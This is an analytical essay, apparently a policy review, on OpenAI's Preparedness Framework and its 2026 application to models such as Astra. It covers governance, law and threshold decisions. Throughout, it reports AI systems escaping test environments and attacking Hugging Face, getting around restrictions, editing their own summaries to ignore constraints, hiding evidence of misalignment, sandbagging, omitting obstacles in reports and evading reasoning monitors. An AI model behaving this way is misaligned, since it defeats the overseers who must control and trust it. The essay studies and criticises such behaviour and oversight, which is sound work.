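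Self-replication is a harder case. It probably meets the last criterion, because people might never find all the copies. OpenAI can measure it to some degree, since it had GPT-4o attempt such tasks 100 times in 2024. It is probably also new, because computer worms have copied themselves for decades but can't earn money to rent their own servers.

The case for tracking replication and long-range autonomy is weakest on plausibility and severity. If a model has no special skill in hacking or biology, it isn't obvious how a thousand copies of it on rented servers would kill thousands of people. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for not tracking either ability, writing that the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", though both could qualify in the future.

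The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI applied its criteria unevenly. It tracks self-improvement even though it would struggle to measure a fivefold speed-up over 2024.

### What the categories would require in-house

| Research Category | The ability | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level harm such as a cyberattack | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
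| Sandbagging | Performing very differently in tests than in real use, which makes the tests invalid | Find a testing method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, without using abilities from a Tracked Category | Make it a Tracked Category |
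| Undermining Safeguards | Acting against its own safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the AI systems that oversee it | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards case that holds up against this behaviour |

The fifth, Nuclear and Radiological, covers weapons work that OpenAI says it can't fully study outside a classified setting.

Long-range Autonomy is narrower than its name suggests. An agent that spends a week proving theorems without help doesn't qualify unless it could also carry out something like a serious cyberattack alone. A model that can do that will usually already be High in a Tracked Category, so the condition in the response excludes few models.

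Inside the company, this response would matter most for biology and self-improvement, because the rules for those categories don't require misalignment safeguards. A research agent rated High in self-improvement would then need a misalignment report as well as protection against theft. But OpenAI left the main decision for later, saying it would set safeguards "milestones" for internal and external deployment as the category matured. It doesn't appear to have published any.

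Sandbagging affects the development limit because the thresholds depend on tests. If a Critical model scores like a High one, OpenAI has no reason to halt development. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 hacking challenges, and its written reasoning suggests that it failed 15 of them on purpose. A cautious tester would count those 15 as successes and score the model at 55 instead of 40. OpenAI doesn't specify how to calculate this upper bound, and the method works only if testers notice the deliberate failures. Apollo found signs of sandbagging in GPT-5.3-Codex partly because it could read the model's reasoning.

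For Undermining Safeguards, OpenAI would require a stronger safeguards case, but version 2 may not require any safeguards case for some in-house models, such as one that is High only in self-improvement. That model might nevertheless be writing the company's monitoring software. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to hide evidence of misalignment show that the concern is real.

The replication response would come too late. OpenAI would start to make replication a Tracked Category only after a model had this ability, and by definition such a model can already cause severe harm. OpenAI would then have to draft thresholds, get a recommendation from the SAG and have leadership approve the change. Meanwhile, nothing in the response would stop staff from training the model further or using it.

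A Research Category can't bring a system under the framework either, because coverage depends on the capability thresholds. A long-running agent that stayed well below High in all three Tracked Categories would be covered only if OpenAI decided the agent substantially advanced the capability frontier.

### How escape lost its limit

OpenAI treated escape much more seriously in the beta framework. Under its model autonomy category, which OpenAI later split up, a model was Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, or if it could self-exfiltrate (copy its own weights out of the company) "under current prevailing security". OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

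Either ability therefore triggered the development limit. In version 2, neither triggers any limit unless the model is also Critical in a Tracked Category.

The self-exfiltration threshold was unusual because it depended on OpenAI's security as well as the model's skill. If an agent working through an engineer's account could both read the weights and write to outside storage, even a fairly ordinary model might be able to escape. OpenAI could quickly fix this by removing one of the two permissions, but the beta framework would have given it a reason to find the weakness before training the model further.

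Version 2 still covers some escapes. OpenAI's description of Critical cyber risk includes attacks on its own infrastructure, so a model skilled enough at hacking to break out would probably trigger the halt clause. The gap is models that escape by easier means, such as finding an exposed password or persuading an employee to help.

OpenAI further weakened its coverage of the second route when it stopped tracking persuasion. Zvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of version 2, that persuasion was "now not even a Research Category". He asked OpenAI's own model, o3, to assess the company's explanation. o3's response called it logically coherent but "strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. The framework still covers some of persuasion, since Long-range Autonomy includes successful social engineering (manipulating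 people into giving access) and Undermining Safeguards includes deception.

The immaturity argument is weakest for models used inside the company. A customer's agent works far from the stored weights, while an in-house research agent may work on the same computers that store them. Self-exfiltration is therefore mainly an internal risk, and a framework that limits development should cover it even if nobody can yet say exactly what an escaped model would do.

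OpenAI promised to halt development until it knew what safeguards a Critical model would need. It had a similar gap in its understanding of how replication leads to severe harm, but there it dropped the limit. It could have kept the beta's two thresholds as placeholders while it did the research.

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns a general-purpose model that the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. This model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, a result OpenAI had announced about two months earlier. During limited and monitored internal use, the model sometimes got around its restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this behavior, and the company paused internal access.

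OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of checking each action separately, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

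To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because OpenAI published no detection rates and tested the monitor on the kind of behaviour that had prompted it.

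OpenAI didn't mention the Preparedness Framework in its account of the pause, and none of the framework's rules seems to have required OpenAI to pause.

The halt clause applies to developing Critical models, and OpenAI didn't designate one until September. OpenAI also paused the use of this model rather than its development, and the fix included more training.

The cybersecurity rule requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI hasn't disclosed this model's cyber level, but High is a reasonable guess because OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February. Even so, the rule probably didn't apply, because OpenAI described the deployment as limited.

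The response for Undermining Safeguards fits the facts best. OpenAI had found that the model tended to work around its restrictions, and if the model was High, the safeguards case would have had to remain sound despite that tendency. But the response is only a potential one, and it doesn't require staff to stop using the model while OpenAI strengthens the case.

Version 2 also makes a general promise that if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and "review the sufficiency" of the safeguards. This promise plausibly covered the situation, but a review can take place while the model stays in use.

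OpenAI appears to have paused access on its own judgement, and the judgement was good. The case somewhat supports its reason for not setting thresholds here, because its existing tests had missed the behaviour. But the measures that worked didn't need a threshold. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group, monitored it, and cut off access when something went wrong. It could have written those steps into the framework as conditions for using any long-running agent in-house. Without such conditions, a team in a hurry could have left the model running without breaking a clear rule.

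### What OpenAI reports about these abilities

Version 2 requires OpenAI to publish capability evaluations for the Tracked Categories but not for the Research Categories. Some relevant findings appear in system cards, such as Apollo's sandbagging results for GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's comments on Astra's autonomy. But OpenAI can't rate a model High or Critical in a Research Category, because these categories don't have those levels.

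System cards are also a poor source of information about models OpenAI has not released. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission in September that its disclosures about misalignment had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited to report several cases together, or had added them to the system cards of newly released models.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, is meant to fix this. Any employee can now flag a case for investigation and ask for public disclosure, although technical staff decide whether to publish. One of the first six reports concerned an unreleased model that had edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances. It warned that the reports didn't show how often misalignment occurs.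 The SAG would most need to know that frequency before recommending a threshold.

Outside testers may supply some of that evidence. Under agreements described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine selected models, including some unreleased ones, to assess whether they could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Such behavior is close to what OpenAI means by Undermining Safeguards.

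As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have turned any Research Category into a Tracked Category, though its Frontier Governance Framework lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as risk categories.

In August, OpenAI began requiring its new monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. This is the closest thing to a new rule for autonomous agents. It depends on a model's general capability and access to tools, so it applies even if the model is not High in any category.

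## Who decides, what can relax the limits, and what the law adds

In both versions of the framework, the CEO or someone the CEO designates decides whether a model is Critical and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI calls this role Leadership, and OpenAI's limits all depend on these decisions.

### From a test result to a decision

Suppose tests suggest, halfway through training, that a model has reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, and the research team wants to carry on.

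| | The beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reports the results** | The Preparedness team, in a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board | Staff whom OpenAI doesn't specify, in reports to the SAG |
| **Who gives advice** | The SAG, whose chair sends Leadership a draft of possible next steps and copies in the board | The SAG, which sends Leadership its recommendations and reasons |
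| **Who decides** | Leadership | Leadership |
| **Who can reverse the decision** | The board | The board |
| **What the board receives** | Appropriate documents, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and any reports its safety committee requires |
| **Outside checks** | Independent auditors check test results and mitigations | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it |
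| **Safety drills** | At least yearly | Lower priority |

Under the beta, the directors would see the result in the same report as the CEO. In version 2, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, but OpenAI dropped the promise to send documents unprompted, which makes it hard for the committee to ask about a checkpoint it doesn't know exists. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, and an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. A model halfway through training is not a release, but the committee's powers under version 2 are broad enough to cover one.

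The SAG isn't independent of the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who has the final say within the group. In the beta, OpenAI said it would consult the board about these appointments, but Version 2 doesn't mention consultation.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI states this in both versions of the framework and adds that the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster". This makes sense in an emergency, when a CEO may need to shut down a dangerous training run without waiting for a committee. But it also lets a CEO keep the run going without waiting for the committee. OpenAI could have limited the power to decisions that reduce risk, and it's hard to see what it would have lost by doing so.

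A halt also seems to need the CEO's agreement. In the beta's worked example, training stops after both the SAG and the CEO accept the forecast. In version 2, the SAG makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Leadership makes "all final decisions". A CEO who disagreed with the SAG could conclude that the model wasn't Critical, so there would be no halt to override.

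Neither version requires anyone to wait for the board, so training could continue while the directors reviewed the decision. A few weeks might be enough to finish the run.

Zvi was pleased that the beta let the board overrule Leadership, because this gave directors "options other than firing the CEO". The board had fired Sam Altman a month before OpenAI published the beta, and he returned within days. Zvi also asked how OpenAI would keep the directors fully informed and make sure they felt able to use their power. OpenAI's promise to send them documents unprompted partly answered this, but version 2 removed it.

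The Preparedness team, which wrote the beta's monthly reports, may no longer exist in its old form. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relayed an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up the team at the end of July. Senior staff in other teams had reportedly taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Breaking up the team would not have violated version 2, which never mentions it.

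In November, OpenAI described its new safety reviews between stages of a model's life and wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. By contrast, under version 2 the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers. OpenAI may only have meant that routine cases go to someone else, but it didn't say which decisions about an unreleased model must reach the SAG.

### Auditors and drills

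In the beta, OpenAI said that independent third parties "will" audit its test results and mitigations, either by repeating the tests or by reviewing the methods. The SAG would decide how often, and Leadership or the board could request more audits. Outside audits were therefore the default, but the commitment was weaker than it sounds because decisions about audits followed the usual process and Leadership made the final decision.

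Version 2 makes outside involvement optional. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators if it "deems" that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The SAG may also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. Because these provisions mostly concern deployments, they may never apply to a model that OpenAI does not release. An auditor under the beta could have caught problems that extra testing would miss, such as staff running a test badly or reporting its results selectively.

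OpenAI wanted the drills to help staff build "muscle memory" for emergencies and find out whether their planned responses would survive "the pressures of our business or our culture". In version 2, it gave drills a lower priority and said it was moving to continuous adversarial testing of its safeguards, an approach it considered more durable.

Adversarial testing is probably the better way to find out whether a sandbox is secure, but it isn't a good test of whether people will stop an expensive training run when the framework requires it. Halting is unusual and has a large, immediate cost, and even in the beta OpenAI described pausing as a last resort. A yearly drill would have let the SAG and the CEO practise a decision that goes against their habits.

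### If a rival goes first

Version 2 contains a way to relax its requirements that the beta didn't have. OpenAI recognises that another company might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
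- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk OpenAI adds to what already exists. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to make a pathogen, OpenAI's refusals protect the world less than before.

The argument is much weaker for a model that might cause harm by itself. If a rival's model has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster this year, and OpenAI's model has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%. The rival's recklessness doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape. Similarly, a second company whose self-improvement research is running out of control adds to the danger. If OpenAI applied its first condition honestly, it would therefore struggle to meet it for the risks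 that matter most during development.

The requirement to stay more protective is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety". It ensures that OpenAI won't have the weakest safeguards, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI's could be nearly as weak. Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition because outsiders could object, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it would announce the change before or after making it.

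It isn't obvious whether a rival's behaviour can cancel the halt, but the more natural reading is that it can't. OpenAI may adjust "the level of safeguards that we require", but the halt is what OpenAI must do while it has no Critical standard, rather than a level of safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the halt appears in a column of "safeguard guidelines", though that is a weak reason to ignore an explicit order to stop.

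The marginal-risk clause could shorten the halt, because OpenAI could cite a rival's model as a reason to set a lower Critical standard. The clause covers Critical systems as well as High ones, and nothing in it rules this out.

A rival can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if the three conditions are not met. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other companies protect their models. If the SAG became more lenient for this reason, OpenAI might not consider it an adjustment and might never announce it.

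The simplest way to relax a limit is to rewrite it. In the beta, any team proposing a change had to submit the evidence for and against it. In version 2, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides. OpenAI has set no notice period or publication deadline for changes, and it can make them while a model is in training. It announced a rewrite in August as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite could well make the limits stricter, but the company is revising its rules just as they begin to restrict it.

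### Requests and demands

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) try to measure how firmly version 2 commits OpenAI to anything. They use affordance theory, which came from psychology and examines what an object makes easy or hard for its users. In the version they apply, an object can demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. For example, a speed bump requests that drivers slow down, while a locked gate refuses to let them through. Only demands and refusals are impossible to work around.

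The researchers applied these terms to passages of version 2 about Leadership, the SAG and the board's safety committee. They also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT. They found that OpenAI requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, and leaves the remaining 18 optional.

That count isn't very damaging, because the catalogue includes problems such as unequal performance across groups, which OpenAI handles elsewhere and never meant this framework to cover. The findings about who decides are more important. Coggins and colleagues found no demands. Version 2 requests that Leadership be accountable to the board's committee, but allows it to reject the SAG's advice and bypass risk evaluations. The strongest wording they found, and the only refusal in their tables, is the "filibuster" passage, which they interpret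 as refusing to let the SAG block Leadership, so it protects the CEO's freedom to decide.

Parts of the analysis are less convincing. The researchers' main reason for finding no demands is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written policy could demand anything, so the method partly determines the conclusion in advance. Their model allows for an object's force to depend on the institutions around it, but they made little use of this and listed the regulatory environment among the things they hadn't systematically analysed.

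They also cite the removal of the Medium level from version 2 as evidence that OpenAI encourages the release of models with that capability. This is a weak inference, since the beta already allowed OpenAI to release Medium models. They describe the CEO, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, relying on OpenAI's announcement from May 2024, but he left the committee that September, a year before the paper appeared.

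For development limits, the biggest gap is that they didn't classify the halt clause or the requirement for safeguards while a Critical model is in development, so their title claims more than their evidence supports. They would probably have classed the halt as a request too, because Leadership also makes the final decision there. The paper's central point still holds. OpenAI's CEO can decide not to meet any apparent obligation in the framework, though the board may intervene.

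### What the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state attorney general can enforce a developer's commitments by seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

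The law applies to the framework that a company publishes to satisfy it. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its framework under the California law. The company says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". The Frontier Governance Framework has no halt clause, even for its top tier of cyber risk, which is nearly identical to the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

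The Preparedness Framework permits OpenAI to continue development only when the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI then documents why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail, drawing on advice from the SAG and, where available, outside experts. If the risk isn't acceptable, OpenAI promises only that it won't deploy the model without further mitigations. A reader can infer that it shouldn't continue development either, but OpenAI doesn't state this.

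The document also covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. That is arguably less than the California law requires, since the law treats such risks as one example of the dangers of internal use. Another danger would be an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack, even if the model obeyed every instruction.

OpenAI did add one safeguard that version 2 doesn't spell out. It promises to include safety margins when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. If OpenAI applied this approach consistently to a model in training, the CEO would find it harder to conclude that a borderline model wasn't Critical.

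California probably couldn't enforce the halt clause directly. The attorney general could argue that the two documents belong together, because OpenAI writes that they jointly "describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on how it governs deployment. But to accept this, a court would have to read that general remark as a promise to follow every rule in the Preparedness Framework. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, it could rely on the Preparedness Framework. After May, OpenAI could answer a similar complaint by pointing to the document it had named instead.

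The attorney general could also bring less direct claims. One is that OpenAI had continued development at an unacceptable level of risk, although OpenAI judges what is acceptable. Another is that OpenAI had violated the California law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI announced that it had halted a training run but secretly continued it, the case would be much stronger than one based on the halt clause.

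The European Union's code of practice probably adds little for a model that OpenAI never releases, because the AI Act behind it mainly regulates models on the European market. The code could matter for a released model that staff also use. OpenAI says it will update its risk report for such a model, as appropriate, if changes in how the model is used or integrated into the company's own systems materially increase the risk. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code, and its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes.

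Enforcement would also depend on someone discovering the violation. The summaries of internal risk that developers send to California are confidential, and outsiders can't distinguish a training run that should have stopped from one that was allowed to continue. Complaints would most likely come from employees. In version 2, OpenAI promises to investigate employees' reports and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it substantiates them, but doesn't specify what happens if the CEO broke the rule.

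## How the limits were applied in 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category, so the last weeks of its development are the only real test of the halt clause so far. During those weeks, OpenAI was also repairing its defences after a security incident. It paused work for both reasons, so some of the pauses were not due to the Preparedness Framework.

*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper published in October, explains that during internal cybersecurity tests in July, the company's models got out of their test environment and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems without being told to target the company. Astra wasn't involved. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, identifies the model mainly responsible as a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had no plans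 to release, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first warned the public about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded from expert assessments and a few days of tests that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

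On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after it first expressed doubts publicly. The *Safety overview* published that day described Astra as the most capable model OpenAI had "ever broadly deployed".

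OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on expert-led tests, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on them. The Critical threshold requires such attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, at every level of severity, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. The published results don't quite demonstrate either. OpenAI could have used that gap to call Astra a very strong High model, and it deserves credit for not doing so. The rating also had fairly few downsides for OpenAI by then, because the company already considered its safeguards good enough for release.

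### Which event caused which pause

| What OpenAI did | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident | Hugging Face |
| Paused RL training for two weeks on models meant for release | Disclosed on 18 August | Hugging Face, by OpenAI's later account |
| Paused Astra work that missed the new security requirements | 7 August | The finding about Astra |
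| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | After the 7 August finding | The finding about Astra |
| Held back its largest planned RL run | Disclosed on 18 August, ended on 28 August | Unclear, probably both |

The dates suggest that the framework did not prompt the two-week pause, although this is the pause observers most often connect with it. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as something it had already done. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, the company wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its training infrastructure.

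OpenAI gave a different impression in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune then explained that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. The statements don't strictly conflict, because the safeguards could have had wider causes than the pause. But a reader of only the August coverage would probably conclude that OpenAI had stopped training because its framework required it.

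OpenAI has shown that it will pause training after its models attack somebody. Capability thresholds are supposed to apply earlier, when a test result is the only sign of danger, and there is less evidence that OpenAI will stop training at that point.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

The halt clause applies until OpenAI has a Critical standard, but the company didn't stop developing Astra. OpenAI said it "delayed parts" of the development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In mid-August, some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements and went ahead, while a "significant number" of other jobs waited. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some releases "but neither is stopping".

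OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, in effect applying the exemption for safety work that it had included in the beta framework but left out of version 2. This was sensible, and it suggests that the company does not interpret "halt" literally.

Whether OpenAI had to halt all development depends on when Astra became Critical under the rule. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. But in February the same kind of uncertainty had led it to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and its Frontier Governance Framework describes this caution as its normal practice. If OpenAI had applied that practice to the halt clause, Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August, 25 days before the formal rating. OpenAI applied its strictest security controls to Astra during that time but never announced that it was treating the model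 as Critical.

OpenAI had intended the large RL run for future versions of Astra, so the run was never subject to the clause if the clause covers only the model that reached the threshold. On a broader reading, the run was the kind of development the clause was written to stop, and OpenAI restarted it four days before publishing either the rating or its goals for Critical safeguards.

### Did OpenAI have a Critical standard?

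OpenAI hasn't published a document with that name. On 7 August it listed types of control, such as isolated test environments, encryption and restricted access to tools. On 1 September it set out two goals that its safeguards must meet at Astra's level, one for malicious users and one for a misaligned model. It also said it had established "higher bars" for the environment where it would train Astra's successors, so more detailed requirements presumably exist inside the company.

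The halt clause doesn't mention publication, so an internal standard would satisfy it. But in the opening of version 2, OpenAI promises to set out how it will "show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the safeguards had to achieve.

OpenAI reported that, in tests with requests designed to get round the model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, and OpenAI has other protections for the requests that the model doesn't refuse. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether there was a pass mark, whether it was 90% or 99%, or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the score.

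### The promised update and the safeguards during training

OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it didn't. This is the clearest gap between what OpenAI wrote and what it did. OpenAI published that expectation 16 months before its first warning about Astra, and for the last six of those months it had been treating new models as High in cybersecurity.

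Version 2 also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development of a Critical model. From 7 August, OpenAI could reasonably meet this requirement by pausing whatever lacked the safeguards. But it was still introducing the safeguards on 18 August, when it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements.

The weeks before 7 August are more worrying. Astra can't have become so capable overnight, and OpenAI has admitted that it wasn't yet monitoring every training run that used tools. Section 4.4 of version 2 calls for extra safeguards as soon as someone forecasts that a model will reach Critical. OpenAI hasn't published a forecast for Astra and may not have made one. In that case, the first warning would have come from testing a model that already had the capability.

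On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk "for release". It didn't say the same about development, only that the new requirements were in place before the large run resumed. In July its public products had stronger safeguards than its researchers' models did, and OpenAI said that, according to later tests, those public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

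The evidence for Astra's good behaviour included a test modelled on that incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The result is less reassuring because Astra may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would elsewhere. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of a later system card, Zvi describes Astra as "already highly evaluation aware", which means that it often recognises tests.

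### Two ways to judge OpenAI's conduct

The argument that OpenAI complied depends on when Astra reached Critical. By this argument, Astra reached Critical under the framework when OpenAI made the determination it announced on 1 September. By then the company had written requirements for models at that level, so the halt clause no longer applied. During August, Astra was a model that might reach Critical, and version 2 requires only additional safeguards for such models. OpenAI added them and paused the work that didn't have them.

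The argument that OpenAI didn't comply starts on 7 August. By its own cautious practice, OpenAI should have halted all development that day until it had a standard. Instead it paused only some work, and it resumed its biggest training run before telling the public what the standard was. It hadn't updated the framework either.

The first reading of the halt clause is probably the better one. Version 2 lets OpenAI determine when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI rounds up when it is uncertain, but no rule requires it to. The problem is that OpenAI also decides when a standard exists, so it can always make sure that one exists before it classifies a model as Critical.

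Nobody appears to have published a detailed argument that OpenAI broke the clause. California sued the company in November, but over its incidents rather than the clause. According to ITPro, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety.

### The eleven-day pause in September

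On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added protections. This was probably a bigger interruption than any in August, because it covered evaluations as well as training.

No capability threshold required it, because OpenAI had discovered that a protection didn't work rather than that a model had a new capability. The halt clause no longer applied either, if the requirements from the summer counted as a Critical standard.

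The requirement for sufficient safeguards during development is a better fit. OpenAI could hardly claim to be minimizing the risk from a model at Astra's level while training it in an environment that had just failed. So version 2 arguably did require OpenAI, by implication, to stop training its Critical models, but it didn't require OpenAI to stop anything else. OpenAI doesn't seem to have justified the pause this way.

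The failure also casts doubt on the summer's requirements. OpenAI had relied on them when it restarted its large RL run on 28 August, and 23 days later it was shutting down training again. It's unclear whether that run was affected. If OpenAI had a Critical standard by September, either the standard had a gap or OpenAI hadn't fully applied it.

The pause had a commercial cost, which OpenAI cited in its November proposal for industry-wide limits on AI capabilities. A News reported that the company believed common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. The point about competition is fair, but OpenAI's own limits depend on its willingness to bear the commercial cost alone.

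### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back, and in November it named the model as an example of one it delays when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

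The decision concerned a release, so the development limit didn't require it, and no capability test seems to have triggered it. A capability threshold may still have mattered indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, as its predecessor was, OpenAI couldn't release it without sufficient safeguards against misalignment, and it is hard to show that safeguards are sufficient when the model exceeds its authority. That rule wouldn't have applied to an equally disobedient model with weak hacking skills.

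OpenAI kept developing the Astra line and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also reported that the new model more often left out known obstacles when describing its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Zvi thought OpenAI had no apparent plan to fix the monitoring problem. OpenAI may have had good reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 and release GPT-6.2, but it hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 met it.

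GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High in self-improvement. This does not rule out that a model kept inside the company, where version 2 requires only protection against theft, reached that level earlier.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI made its most important additions of the autumn outside the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases, or something close to them, before any frontier RL run continues. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that one is harder to write for AI than for aviation, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

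A safety case requires someone to argue that it is safe to continue training, whereas version 2 lets training continue unless a test shows that a model has reached Critical. The argument has to cover the environment and the staff as well as the model's abilities, so a failure like the one on 20 September could defeat it even if the model was not near any threshold. It also matters much less whether a model is hiding its abilities in tests, because a low score is no longer enough for training to continue.

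The weak point of the safety cases is that OpenAI both writes and judges them. It hasn't published a pass mark, a rule about what happens if staff disagree, or a completed safety case for a training run. By November it described safety cases as a process it had already introduced. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, which is closer to a real development limit than most of what is in the framework.

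### The outside assessors

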